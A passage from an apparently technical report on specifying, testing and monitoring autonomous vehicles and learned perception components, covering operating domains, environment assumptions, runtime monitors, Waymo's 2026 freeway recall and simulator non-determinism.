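| German ratio of dogs to cats (3 to 4) | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The first tester's 94% is (100 × 85% + 900 × 95%) / 1,000, and the other figures are calculated the same way. Both testers stayed inside the domain "pictures of cats and dogs in Germany", but the program passes one test and fails the other. If d is the share of dogs, the accuracy is 95% − 10% × d, so the developer keeps the promise only if dogs make up no more than half of the pictures. If the domain doesn't specify d, the accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The 93% accuracy target for SMIRK's pedestrian detector is underspecified in the same way unless its developers also specify the mix of test scenes.

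Even that range holds only if all dogs are equally hard to recognise. Suppose a third of dogs are black, and the program is right on 65% of those and 95% of the rest. It still averages 85% on dogs, but would score 65% on a test set of only black dogs. Wiesbrock therefore asks modellers to keep dividing the categories until the failure rate is probably the same throughout each one, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources, and recommends making the model as fine as possible.

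The model begins with an ontology, a structured list of the things in the domain, their properties and their relations. Wind, for instance, may be calm, weak, moderate or strong. Each combination of such categories is one abstract test case, and there are far too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand. Instead, the modeller enters how common each category is on its own and adds simple functions for the dependencies, such as fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then computes probabilities for the combinations. Testers can draw cases at random from this model or use it to reweight the results of their existing tests. The second tester, for example, could weight the results for dogs at 3/7 and cats at 4/7 to get 90.7%.

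Wiesbrock shows how to build such a model for automatic trains, with tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. The evidence that it improves testing comes from earlier experiments on a simple example, where even rough frequencies gave better results than a test set that covered the combinations evenly. These experiments give the idea some support, but they don't show how well anyone can estimate the frequencies for a real railway or city. Germany has statistics on pets, but figures for people who push bicycles across unlit roads are harder to find, and there are no figures for a kind of vehicle that does not exist yet. The number of tests needed to measure a very rare failure is also a problem.

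An overall failure rate can also hide a fault. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train is allowed to miss at most one person in 100 million on the tracks. It misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion but two dark-skinned people in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the train misses dark-skinned people 200 times as often. Wiesbrock therefore applies the limit to each group separately.

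### Whether a neural network has the same domain

The variables described so far are ones that people chose and understand. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper by Ryan and McDermid for the 2024 SAFECOMP computer safety conference, argues that a description built from such variables cannot tell engineers where a neural network will work. The network's output depends on the array of numbers it receives. Fog is difficult for people but need not be difficult for the network, which may fail on a scene that people find easy. Engineers who arrange their tests by human categories may therefore miss the network's weak points and become too confident.

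Ryan and McDermid's best example is a photograph of street art on a building, which the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. Any operating domain for city driving would include painted walls, but nobody would think to list them as a difficulty. Ryan and McDermid also cite the changing classifications of the pedestrian before the crash in Tempe. This example is weaker, because an ordinary checklist could have reminded the engineers to allow for jaywalkers.

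Two cases show that the mismatch exists but not how common it is. Human descriptions are still useful, since a car that is not driven in snow will not have to interpret images of falling snow. But they cannot guarantee that the network will cope with every image that arises inside the described domain. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the trained network to find its actual domain, translating the result into terms that safety engineers can use, and designing safeguards for the gaps. They are unsure whether this is feasible, and any retraining could change the network's actual domain.

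In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) use separate descriptions of the operating environment for the aircraft and the network. They start with the conditions in which the aircraft must operate, assign some of them to a subsystem, then some of those to the learned component and finally to the model inside it. At each step, engineers can restate the conditions in terms that suit that level. For a camera system, the parameters include brightness, contrast and blur, so "fog" could become "contrast below a certain value", which a program can measure in the image itself.

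Kaakai and colleagues give the example of a learned component that helps with take-off. Its domain covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes at or above sea level and have other parts of the component handle lower ones. The speed range shows the kind of mistake they want engineers to look for, because heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Unless the developers mean to exclude these aircraft, the range should extend further, perhaps to Mach 0.5.

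This reply works for conditions that degrade an image, because fog, darkness and a dirty lens leave traces that a program can measure. It does not work for the content of the image, because three numbers for overall brightness, contrast and blur cannot determine the 360,960 pixels that SMIRK's detector receives. Turning a photograph of a street upside down leaves all three unchanged, but a detector trained on upright scenes may well fail on it. The painted bus could also have normal values.

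Kaakai and colleagues call such cases "novelty" data. These data lie inside the domain by every listed parameter, but would lie outside it if the engineers had listed one more. The label is useful once somebody has found the problem, but it doesn't help engineers find the missing parameter. Image-level conditions are therefore a good way to close open ranges, but Ryan and McDermid's objection still stands for missing variables and new objects.

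### Waymo's closed freeways

In June 2026 Waymo recalled cars again because they could enter freeway construction zones closed to traffic and keep driving at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that this increases the risk of a collision. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that no injuries or deaths were reported.

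NHTSA (2026) puts the number of vehicles potentially affected at 3,871, which press reports round to nearly 4,000. These cars use Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. They are not the company's whole fleet, because its new vans run on a sixth generation, according to InsideEVs. The figure does not measure how many cars went wrong, because a software recall covers every vehicle that carries the software.

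According to coverage of the filing, the car failed to recognise the closure in some cases and prioritised avoiding another hazard in others. Outsiders can't read Waymo's specification, so they can say only conditionally whether a perfect implementation of it would have prevented the incidents, and the answer differs between the two causes.

Suppose the specification forbids the car from entering a lane closed by signs or cones. If the car enters one because it failed to recognise the closure, it has broken the rule, and the fault lies in the implementation, as it did with the lawnmower and the hedgehog. In both cases, the verdict would be different if the specification set only a success rate.

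If a car entered the closed lane to avoid something else, the question is which of two conflicting rules should take priority. If the specification ranked them and the software got the order wrong, the fault is again in the implementation. If the specification did not rank them, it was incomplete, and even a perfect implementation could have made the same choice.

Alternatively, Waymo may have excluded closed freeways from the domain. The design would then have relied on the false assumption that the cars would never encounter one or would recognise it in time to stay out.

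Whichever of these is right, the incidents are poor evidence that engineers cannot describe a construction zone. PAS 1883 has listed roadworks and construction detours since 2020, and ISO 34503 adds mobile work zones, so any developer could have included them. The incidents do show that naming a condition is not enough if the car cannot recognise it. Waymo's remedies fit this reading, since one narrows the domain and the other improves the driving. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self-driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* (2026), the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on software that would keep the cars out of such zones.

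Neowin reports that Waymo's safety committee began reviewing the Phoenix incidents on April 20, so the seven in San Francisco happened after the company knew of the problem, which makes the case more serious. The repetition suggests that the problem is hard, but it is unclear whether the difficulty is in writing the rule or following it.

A police roadblock shows what a domain description leaves out. PAS 1883 has an entry for special vehicles such as police cars, so a developer can declare that the system works when they are present. But a patrol car driving in traffic and a line of patrol cars blocking the road would both count as "present", and only the second is an order to stay back. ISO 34503 leaves the behaviour of other road users to test scenarios, which it treats as separate from the domain. A developer could therefore complete the taxonomy correctly without specifying what the car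 should do when police block the road.

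## Assumptions about the environment and how they are checked

The PAS 1883 entry for police cars doesn't show which facts about police cars a particular design depends on. Engineers can instead start from the requirement and ask what must be true of the surroundings for the system to meet it. The answer is usually much shorter than a description of a city street, because most of what happens on a street doesn't affect whether a car stops in time.

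In Jackson's line E, S ⊢ R, this means fixing S and R and solving for E. The argument about the car braking from 70 km/h assumed that the brakes slow it by at least 7 metres per second every second. But the car still has about 68 metres of road when the brakes begin to act, so the deceleration it needs is v²/2d, where v is its speed and d is that distance, or about 2.8 metres per second every second. A deceleration of at least 2.8 is therefore the weakest assumption about braking that supports the conclusion. With a weaker assumption, the car may hit the pedestrian, and a stronger one excludes roads on which it would have stopped in time.

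### Walls that may move

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot whose specification requires it never to hit a wall. A synthesiser is a program that tries to build a controller that satisfies a specification in every environment the assumptions allow. If the engineers state no assumptions, a wall could move into the robot however it steers, so the synthesiser reports that no controller exists. Once the engineers add the assumption that walls do not move, the synthesiser can build one. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that people fill such gaps with common sense when they receive an instruction.

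A specification is satisfiable if at least one trace satisfies it. It is realisable if some controller can make every trace satisfy it, whatever the environment does. If walls can move, "never hit a wall" is satisfiable, because the walls might stay out of the way, but it is not realisable. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) presents a method that takes such a specification φ and computes a condition ψ on the environment, as unrestrictive as possible, so that "if ψ, then φ" is realisable. The method needs only the specification, so engineers can use it before they have a design.

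The warehouse example comes from *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics* (Maoz and Ringert, 2018), which used a forklift made of Lego. Maoz and Ringert began with five informal requirements, such as "do not run into obstacles", none of which mentioned an assumption. The finished specification has 12 guarantees and nine assumptions. One assumption is that the station sensor's reading does not change while the forklift is standing still. Without it, the sensor might stop detecting a station just as the forklift stopped there to unload.

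### Spurious alarms and empty guarantees

If assumptions are too weak, a verifier reports failures that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues explain that engineers who verify device drivers usually let the model of the environment do more than the real one can. This is acceptable because a device driver has a small, well-defined interface. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues expect the same approach to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless. If any parked car may swerve out at any moment, the verifier finds a crash for every design, and engineers cannot tell which design is better.

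Assumptions that are too strong cause the opposite problem. "If ψ, then φ" is true whenever ψ is false, so a controller can satisfy it by making ψ false instead of achieving φ. In Maoz and Ringert's forklift example, suppose the engineers assume that the station reading never changes while the forklift stands still and that the forklift will always eventually find another station. A controller can then park the forklift between two stations for ever. The reading stays at "no station", which makes the second assumption false, so the forklift meets its specification without delivering any loads. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, a case study of people using a synthesiser, Ma'ayan and Maoz (2023) list both unrealisable specifications and this kind of loophole among the problems that hinder the technique's use.

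One remedy is to define assumptions more carefully. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) treats an assumption as the set of environment strategies that keep it true no matter what the system does. No strategy can keep both forklift assumptions true if the forklift parks between stations, so the set is empty and the engineers know something is wrong. They could instead assume the forklift will find a station if it keeps driving.

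Programs can also search for a good assumption. The algorithm in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) starts from a requirement on a model's outputs and proposes a condition on its inputs, written in signal temporal logic. It then looks for an input that meets the condition but leads to a forbidden output. Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) describe a trade-off between soundness and informativeness in *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*. For the braking car, "deceleration of at least 7" is sound but uninformative, because it excludes a wet road that allows a deceleration of 5, on which the car would still stop with 30 metres to spare. They tested their method on models from Lockheed Martin and on part of a satellite's control system.

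These programs need a model that they can run or analyse. A model of a camera and a neural network is the hardest part to supply. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that tools for verifying networks directly work only on networks of modest size, and that realistic sensors are hard to model.

### Leaving the network out

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoid this difficulty by analysing the rest of the system and calculating what it needs from the network. They model an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway as two parts. M₁ contains the controller and a model of how the aircraft moves, and M₂ contains the camera and the network. M₂ receives the aircraft's actual position, as a view of the taxiway, and returns an estimate of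 it, which the controller uses to steer.

Their method rests on a rule of assume-guarantee reasoning:

1. Whenever M₁ is part of a system that satisfies the assumption A, that system satisfies the property P.
2. M₂ satisfies A.
3. Therefore M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The engineers want the weakest A that makes the first line true. The algorithm finds it in five steps.

1. It adds an error state to M₁, which M₁ enters as soon as P fails, and hides every event except actual positions and estimates.
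2. It works backwards from the error state. If M₁ can get there from some other state by a hidden event or a change in the actual position, that state becomes an error too, because the network cannot prevent either. The algorithm goes no further back when the last event was an estimate, since a different estimate could have avoided the error.
3. It merges states that an observer of the remaining events cannot tell apart. If any state in a merged group is an error, the whole group becomes one.
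4. It adds the sequences of events that M₁ never produces and places no restriction on them.
5. It deletes the error state and every transition into it. The remaining sequences make up A.

Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that if the observer can see both actual positions and estimates, M₂ satisfies this A exactly when the whole system satisfies P. The assumption therefore rules out only networks that could take the aircraft off the taxiway.

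### Three positions on a taxiway

In a smaller example that can be worked by hand, an aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right of a taxiway. It moves one place to the right if the estimate of its position is "left", moves one place to the left if the estimate is "right", and goes straight on if the estimate is "centre".

| Actual position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
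|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to centre | Stays on left | Leaves taxiway |
| Centre | Moves to right | Stays in centre | Moves to left |
| Right | Leaves taxiway | Stays on right | Moves to centre |

Only two of the nine combinations are fatal, so the weakest assumption is that the network never answers "right" when the aircraft is on the left and never answers "left" when it is on the right. Four of the other seven combinations are wrong answers that do no immediate harm. This assumption gives the network a precise specification that is much easier to meet than "always be correct" and does not require anyone to define a taxiway in pixels.

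To check this assumption during operation, however, a runtime monitor would need the aircraft's actual position, and the aircraft uses the network because that position is not otherwise available. A monitor that receives only the estimates, and not the starting position, must allow for all three positions. An estimate of "right" would be fatal if the aircraft were on the left, and vice versa, so the monitor can accept only "centre". The aircraft could then still be in any of the three positions, so the same reasoning applies to each later estimate, and the monitor has to forbid every steering correction. Yet a broken network that outputs "centre" for every image would pass.

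If the monitor is given the aircraft's starting position, the centre, it can do much better. After the estimate "left", the aircraft must be on the right, so the monitor rejects another "left" but accepts "right". It is calculating the position from the commands, by dead reckoning. This works only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model predicts. Suppose a gust of wind can push it one place to either side after each command. After one "centre" it could be anywhere on the taxiway. Even a second "centre" would be unsafe, because the aircraft might already be at the edge and the next gust could push it off. The monitor would therefore have to reject every estimate from the second onwards.

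### The taxiing aircraft

The real case uses TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading angle. The two safety properties are that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the line and that its heading stays within 35 degrees of it. Păsăreanu and colleagues first checked the controller with perfect estimates and found no errors. They then computed the assumption over estimates alone, using three bands for heading and between three and 101 for distance.

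| Distance bands | Possible estimates | States in M₁ | States in assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 seconds |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 seconds |

The assumption stays small even when M₁ is large, and a laptop can compute it.

They also used actual positions to derive rules for single images. For example, if the aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres to the right of the line and pointing at least 12 degrees further right, the only safe estimates are the three, out of nine possible, that make the controller turn left. The company that supplied the safety properties is using such rules to help work out requirements for its networks. An algorithm produced a specification for this aircraft's learned perception component, which is good evidence against the claim that nobody can write one for such components.

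The second line of the assume-guarantee rule requires a proof that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, which Păsăreanu and colleagues consider infeasible. Instead, they use the assumption over estimates as a monitor, and the system aborts if the network violates it. To estimate how often this would happen, they measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used the error frequencies in a probabilistic model. With the monitor, the modelled aircraft never violated either safety property, but the probability that it would abort at some point approached 1 as the run grew longer. This probability rose more slowly with a more accurate network.

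The guarantee also depends on the model's assumptions that the aircraft starts from a known position and that each command has exactly one outcome. The monitor is therefore again using dead reckoning, and it could lose track of the aircraft in wind or on a slippery surface. Aborting must also be safe. An aircraft can brake on a taxiway, but it cannot simply stop when it is about to touch down.

### Checking assumptions during operation

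Seshia and colleagues propose a more general version of this idea, called introspective environment modelling. The designers look for assumptions that are sufficient for the specification and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. If a person is supervising, the assumptions should also be understandable, so that the system can explain why it may fail. These aims can conflict, because the weakest assumption may be a long formula about things no sensor measures, and the designers may have to settle for a stronger one. To keep its distance, for example, a car might need to track the speed of every nearby vehicle, which it can measure, and their drivers' intentions, which it has to guess. By 2017, Seshia and colleagues had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

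A monitor can check an assumption only if somebody has stated it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. They express the role of an assumption in one line:

(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is the data used in design, w is the real system, and e is its real environment. Ĝ is the guarantee proved about the model, and G is the corresponding claim about the world. The assumption A is a statement about u, which stands for m, x, w and e together. For example, "no distribution shift" compares the design data with the data the system encounters in use. If A is false, G might still be true, but the proof no longer supports it.

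Li and colleagues found that assumptions about sensing and perception were often underspecified and assumptions about neural networks were rarely explicit. They excluded papers without obvious guarantees, so the literature as a whole may well be worse.

Developers can also monitor the conditions in a system's operational design domain. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a car that parks itself. Measurements of fog, rain and light enter a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, along with estimates of the uncertainty in the detector and its data. The network outputs the probability that the detector is working correctly, with a variance. The paper also refines the limits of the domain by learning rules from simulated runs. One of these rules shows why a person should review them. In certain conditions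 of light, speed and rain, it places the car inside the domain if the fog value is at most 2,615 and outside if it is higher. The paper's table gives fog as visibility in metres. In that unit, the rule allows thick fog and forbids thin fog.

### How well monitors detect trouble

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted range for an approach. The out-of-distribution monitor measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges, and rejects images whose values were rare in training. The model-scope monitor compares the network's internal values with those it produced when it was right.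 The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The figures below are percentages of all images.

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model-scope | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

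Together the monitors catch about half of the network's errors, but they also reject 41% of all images. They catch errors on 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The network is wrong on 17.7% of the images they accept, compared with 20.2% of all images. Only the model-scope monitor is clearly better than chance on its own, since the network is wrong on 38% of the images it rejects.

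These figures somewhat understate how well the domain monitor does its job, which is to enforce the declared limits whether or not the network would have coped beyond them. The test also counts a detection as wrong unless it overlaps closely with the true runway, which raises the number of errors. Dario and colleagues deliberately chose a simple out-of-distribution monitor to illustrate the principle, so the experiment is weak evidence about the best monitors available. They conclude that monitors currently reject too much for use in safety-critical systems.

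A second experiment, with artificially damaged images, shows that a monitor of this kind can miss most of a network's errors. When the images were moderately out of focus, the network failed on 42% of them and the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every one. With a frosted-glass effect, also of medium severity, the network failed on 39% of the images, but the monitor caught only 6 of those 39 percentage points. Presumably the frosting left the four measurements within their usual ranges.

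In *What Did I Learn?* (2025), Braat, Buermann and colleagues tried to predict when a learned route planner for driving would make mistakes. Their score rises with the number of similar scenes in the training data and falls with the complexity of the scene. They trained the planner on data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. The score did fall as the planner's errors grew, but the correlations were only about −0.09 to −0.10, so it accounts for roughly 1% of the variation in error. The score also depends on a list of nine patterns, such as "on a roundabout" or "vehicle driving ahead". More than 7,000 scenes in the two cities matched none of them. In one of these scenes, the car seems to have been in a car park. The list left out a relevant part of the environment, which is the same problem the score was supposed to deal with.

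Novelty detectors compare each new object with what the network learned from its training data. According to the National Academies, this can fail because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If a new kind of object differs from familiar ones in a feature that never varied in training, the network may represent it as something familiar, and the detector will not raise an alarm. For example, recognising pedestrians in single images does not require representing speed, so a network trained on that task may represent a person on an electric scooter as an ordinary pedestrian. More varied training data reduce the risk, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that will matter.

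### Why most alarms may be false

Even an excellent detector will raise mostly false alarms if the event it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a car is outside its domain in 0.1% of its driving minutes, and its detector raises an alarm in 99% of those minutes and in 1% of all others. In 100,000 minutes of driving, the detector would raise about 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

- The car is outside its domain for 100 minutes, and the detector raises an alarm in 99 of them.
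- The car is inside its domain for 99,900 minutes, and the detector raises an alarm in 999 of them.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms (9%) are correct. To make half of them correct, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% without missing more real departures. The runway monitors had a much easier task in this respect, because the network was wrong on one image in five. Even so, the network had misjudged only about a quarter of the images they rejected.

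Waiting for several alarms in a row would help if the detector's mistakes were independent, but a smear on the lens can cause the same false alarm every minute.

Whether 9% is good enough depends on how the car responds to an alarm. If it pulls over every time, it will make a needless stop about once every 100 minutes, and stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. The National Academies suggest a milder response for a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, which is to slow down and move closer until the cameras have a better view. This is less disruptive, so it is acceptable even if the car does it many times for each real hazard.

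### Whether the problem has moved into the sensor

E1, one of the four assumptions behind the braking car, is that the radar measures distance and speed correctly. The car can check this by comparing the radar with a second sensor, and the check misses an error only if both sensors are wrong in the same way. Monitoring therefore replaces an assumption about the street with the assumption that the two sensors won't share such an error, which engineers can test in advance.

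E3 concerns the brakes, and the car may discover the ice only when it brakes for a pedestrian. If it detects the ice earlier, perhaps by braking lightly on an empty stretch, it can slow down to make the safety argument valid again. Its specification triggers braking only when a collision is less than 4 seconds away. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the car can then stop for a stationary pedestrian if it is travelling at no more than about 50 km/h. At that speed, it would cover 56 metres in 4 seconds, and it needs 7 metres before the brakes act and another 48 to stop.

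Monitoring helps much less with E4, the assumption that the pedestrian stays put. A monitor can detect that someone has stepped off the kerb, but by then it may be too late to brake, so the designers still have to assume something about how suddenly and how fast people move.

E2 states that the camera image shows any pedestrian within 80 metres. The car cannot confirm this from the image alone, because a person hidden behind a van does not appear in it. Another sensor might detect fog, but it will not detect the person if the van blocks its view too. Monitoring E2 therefore depends mostly on whether the other sensor can detect what the camera misses. Checking the detector's answers raises the same problem, because a monitor that could always tell when the detector had missed a pedestrian would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

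But a monitor can detect that something is wrong without having the right answer. Dario and colleagues mention monitors that look for inconsistencies over time, such as an object that disappears or changes its label from one image to the next. Before the crash in Tempe, the Uber car's system kept changing its classification of the woman. A monitor could have raised an alarm about those changes without identifying her, and the car could have started to slow down. Whether this would work in general also depends on how often labels change when nothing is wrong.

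## What non-deterministic behaviour means

A detector that keeps changing its label for the same pedestrian may be responding to slight changes in the image, or it may produce different labels for an identical image. Only the second case fits the usual definition of non-determinism, in which more than one behaviour is possible from the same described state and input. This definition still covers several kinds of non-determinism, and engineers who want less variation need to know which kind they face, because they may need to change the specification, the environment assumptions, the program or the computer.

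### Four meanings and a fixed choice

Suppose a driverless car arrives at a car park with four free spaces, and its specification allows it to take any of them. "Non-deterministic" can then mean four things.

- The specification leaves the implementer free. A programmer may write a rule that picks the nearest space, the widest one or any other, and all of these programs comply.
- The model of the environment contains a worst-case choice. Another driver may take any of the four spaces first, and a verifier has to check that the car copes whichever one it is.
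- The car's behaviour is stochastic. Its program draws a random number to choose a space, perhaps to spread a fleet of cars around the car park.
- The car's behaviour is irreproducible. Its program should pick the space with the highest score, but two scores are almost equal, and a rounding error that differs from run to run decides between them.

When a choice is left to the programmer, only one option has to work, but an autonomous car has to work however its environment behaves. Seshia and colleagues mention that researchers have modelled people both as worst-case and as stochastic processes. If a pedestrian steps in front of the car once in a million encounters, the design is unsafe under a worst-case model but has a small probability of a crash under a stochastic one.

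A fixed but unstated choice is easy to mistake for non-determinism. Perhaps the car always takes the free space nearest the exit, but nobody has written this down. Someone who reads the specification then cannot predict which space the car will take, even though its choice is fixed. A tester can check for this by putting the car in the same car park again, with the same free spaces, and seeing whether it makes the same choice.

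If a system gives two different answers for the same described state and input, something outside that description affects the choice, possibly a random draw in the program. Engineers can check for this by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its "random" sequence. If the answers still differ, the cause is irreproducibility or an input that the description left out, such as the time of day.

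Getting the same answer on repeated runs is weaker evidence, because a non-deterministic system can repeat itself by chance. A car that picks one of four spaces at random gives the same answer twice a quarter of the time, and five times in a row once in 256 attempts. Rare variation is even easier to miss. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) reports early tests in which 997 of 1,000 runs of a simulation were practically identical, but the other three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. At that rate, someone who stopped after 100 runs would have a 74% chance of seeing no such deviation.

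A fixed choice can also change without warning. Chance and colleagues give the example of A*, a route-finding algorithm often used in simulators. When two options look equally good, a common version of A* breaks the tie according to how it has arranged them in memory. On one computer, a simulated pedestrian may take the same route every time, then take a different one after a software update changes that arrangement, even though nobody has edited the route-finding code. Training a network also settles many choices that nobody specified, so two equally accurate detectors may treat a person on a scooter differently.

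### What a set of traces cannot require

The specification "output 0 or 1 at each step" allows any sequence of 0s and 1s. A system can meet it by always outputting 0, by alternating between 0 and 1, or by tossing a coin at each step. But suppose the system is a security robot that turns left on 0 and right on 1, and its owner doesn't want burglars to be able to predict its route. The owner then needs a specification that the coin-tossing robot meets and the other two don't.

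No set of allowed traces can allow a robot that outputs coin tosses and rule out one that always outputs 0. The coin-tossing robot can produce any sequence of 0s and 1s, so it complies only if the set contains every such sequence, including the endless run of 0s that the other robot produces.

A set of traces cannot require consistency between runs either, unless it also fixes the output. Suppose the owner would accept a robot that always outputs 0 or one that always outputs 1, but not one that outputs only 0s on Monday and only 1s on Tuesday. To allow both acceptable robots, the set must contain the all-0 trace and the all-1 trace. The unwanted robot produces only these two traces, so it meets the specification. The owner can exclude it only by removing one of the traces, which also excludes one of the acceptable robots.

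Both requirements are hyperproperties, which are conditions on the set of traces that a system can produce, rather than on each trace separately. It may take two traces to show a violation, each of which would be acceptable on its own. Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, includes hyperproperties in a list of the kinds of specification that learned components need. One of them is that similar inputs get similar actions:

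For all runs r and r′: d(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ d(u, u′) ≤ δ

Here x and x′ are the inputs in the two runs, u and u′ are the actions, and d measures how far apart two inputs or two actions are. For a braking car, ε might be 10 centimetres in the pedestrian's position, and δ half a metre per second squared in the braking. If ε and δ are both zero, the formula requires the same action whenever the input is the same, which is consistency between runs. The security robot instead needs there to be, at every step, two runs that were identical until then and differ at that step. The owner would also need a logic with probabilities to require that left and right are equally likely.

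To apply the formula, engineers have to decide what counts as similar. Two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel if a cloud passes. Seshia suggests comparing the scenes instead of the images, and using a renderer to turn each scene into an image for the network.

On/off decisions also make the formula impossible to satisfy for all inputs. Suppose a car can only brake fully or not at all, and it brakes for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead but not for one 100 metres ahead. If the pedestrian moves away 10 centimetres at a time, the car must switch from braking to not braking at one of those steps, so two similar inputs get opposite actions. Engineers can make the braking increase gradually, or apply the formula only around chosen inputs that are far from the switching point.

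### Where irreproducibility comes from

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, because the computer loses the 0.1 when it adds it to such a large number. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in many different orders.

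Rounding makes results irreproducible only when something changes the order of the additions. Chance and colleagues point out that the same additions in the same order give the same error every time. Thread scheduling may change the order. A processor divides its work among threads, which run side by side. If each thread adds its result to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of the additions depends on which thread finishes first.

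Thinking Machines traced the variation in language models' answers mainly to batch size, rather than to threads, which many people blame. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the number of requests, which varies with the server's load, affects the order in which it adds numbers. To test this, the company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token (a word or part of a word), to zero, so the model should always have chosen the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". After the company rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order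 of the additions, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Whether the original server was deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given the same requests from all users, it always returned the same answers. But a single user does not know or control what the others ask. An incomplete description of the environment can therefore make a deterministic system look non-deterministic.

Driving simulators have further sources of variation because many use game engines. A game engine calculates movement in short time steps, and in some settings the length of a step depends on how long the computer took to draw the previous image. On a busy computer, the same car may then follow a slightly different path, which game developers have little reason to prevent.

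### How much driving simulators vary

Chance and colleagues measured the variation in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. They set up six scenarios at a T-junction in which cars and pedestrians followed fixed routes, ran each 1,000 times, and recorded all positions every 0.1 seconds. They kept the time step fixed and varied the load on the computer by running other software. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any position at any moment. Chance and colleagues regarded up to 1 centimetre as acceptable.

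| Scenario | Whole run, any load | Before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A car that misses a pedestrian by 5 centimetres in one run could hit the pedestrian in the next if its position varies by 7 centimetres. Chance and colleagues recommend ending a test as soon as a collision occurs, because movements after a collision are not reproducible.

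Their cars followed fixed routes, so the study does not show what happens when a driving system reacts to these small differences. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tested this in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, using five combinations of simulator, driving system and road type. They ran each randomly generated test ten times and counted the flaky tests, meaning those that passed on some runs and failed on others. They checked up to four requirements, such as staying in the lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. The table shows the requirement with the most flaky tests in each combination.

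| Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (several networks and a conventional controller) | 1,000 | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (a single network) | 100 | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, town with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |

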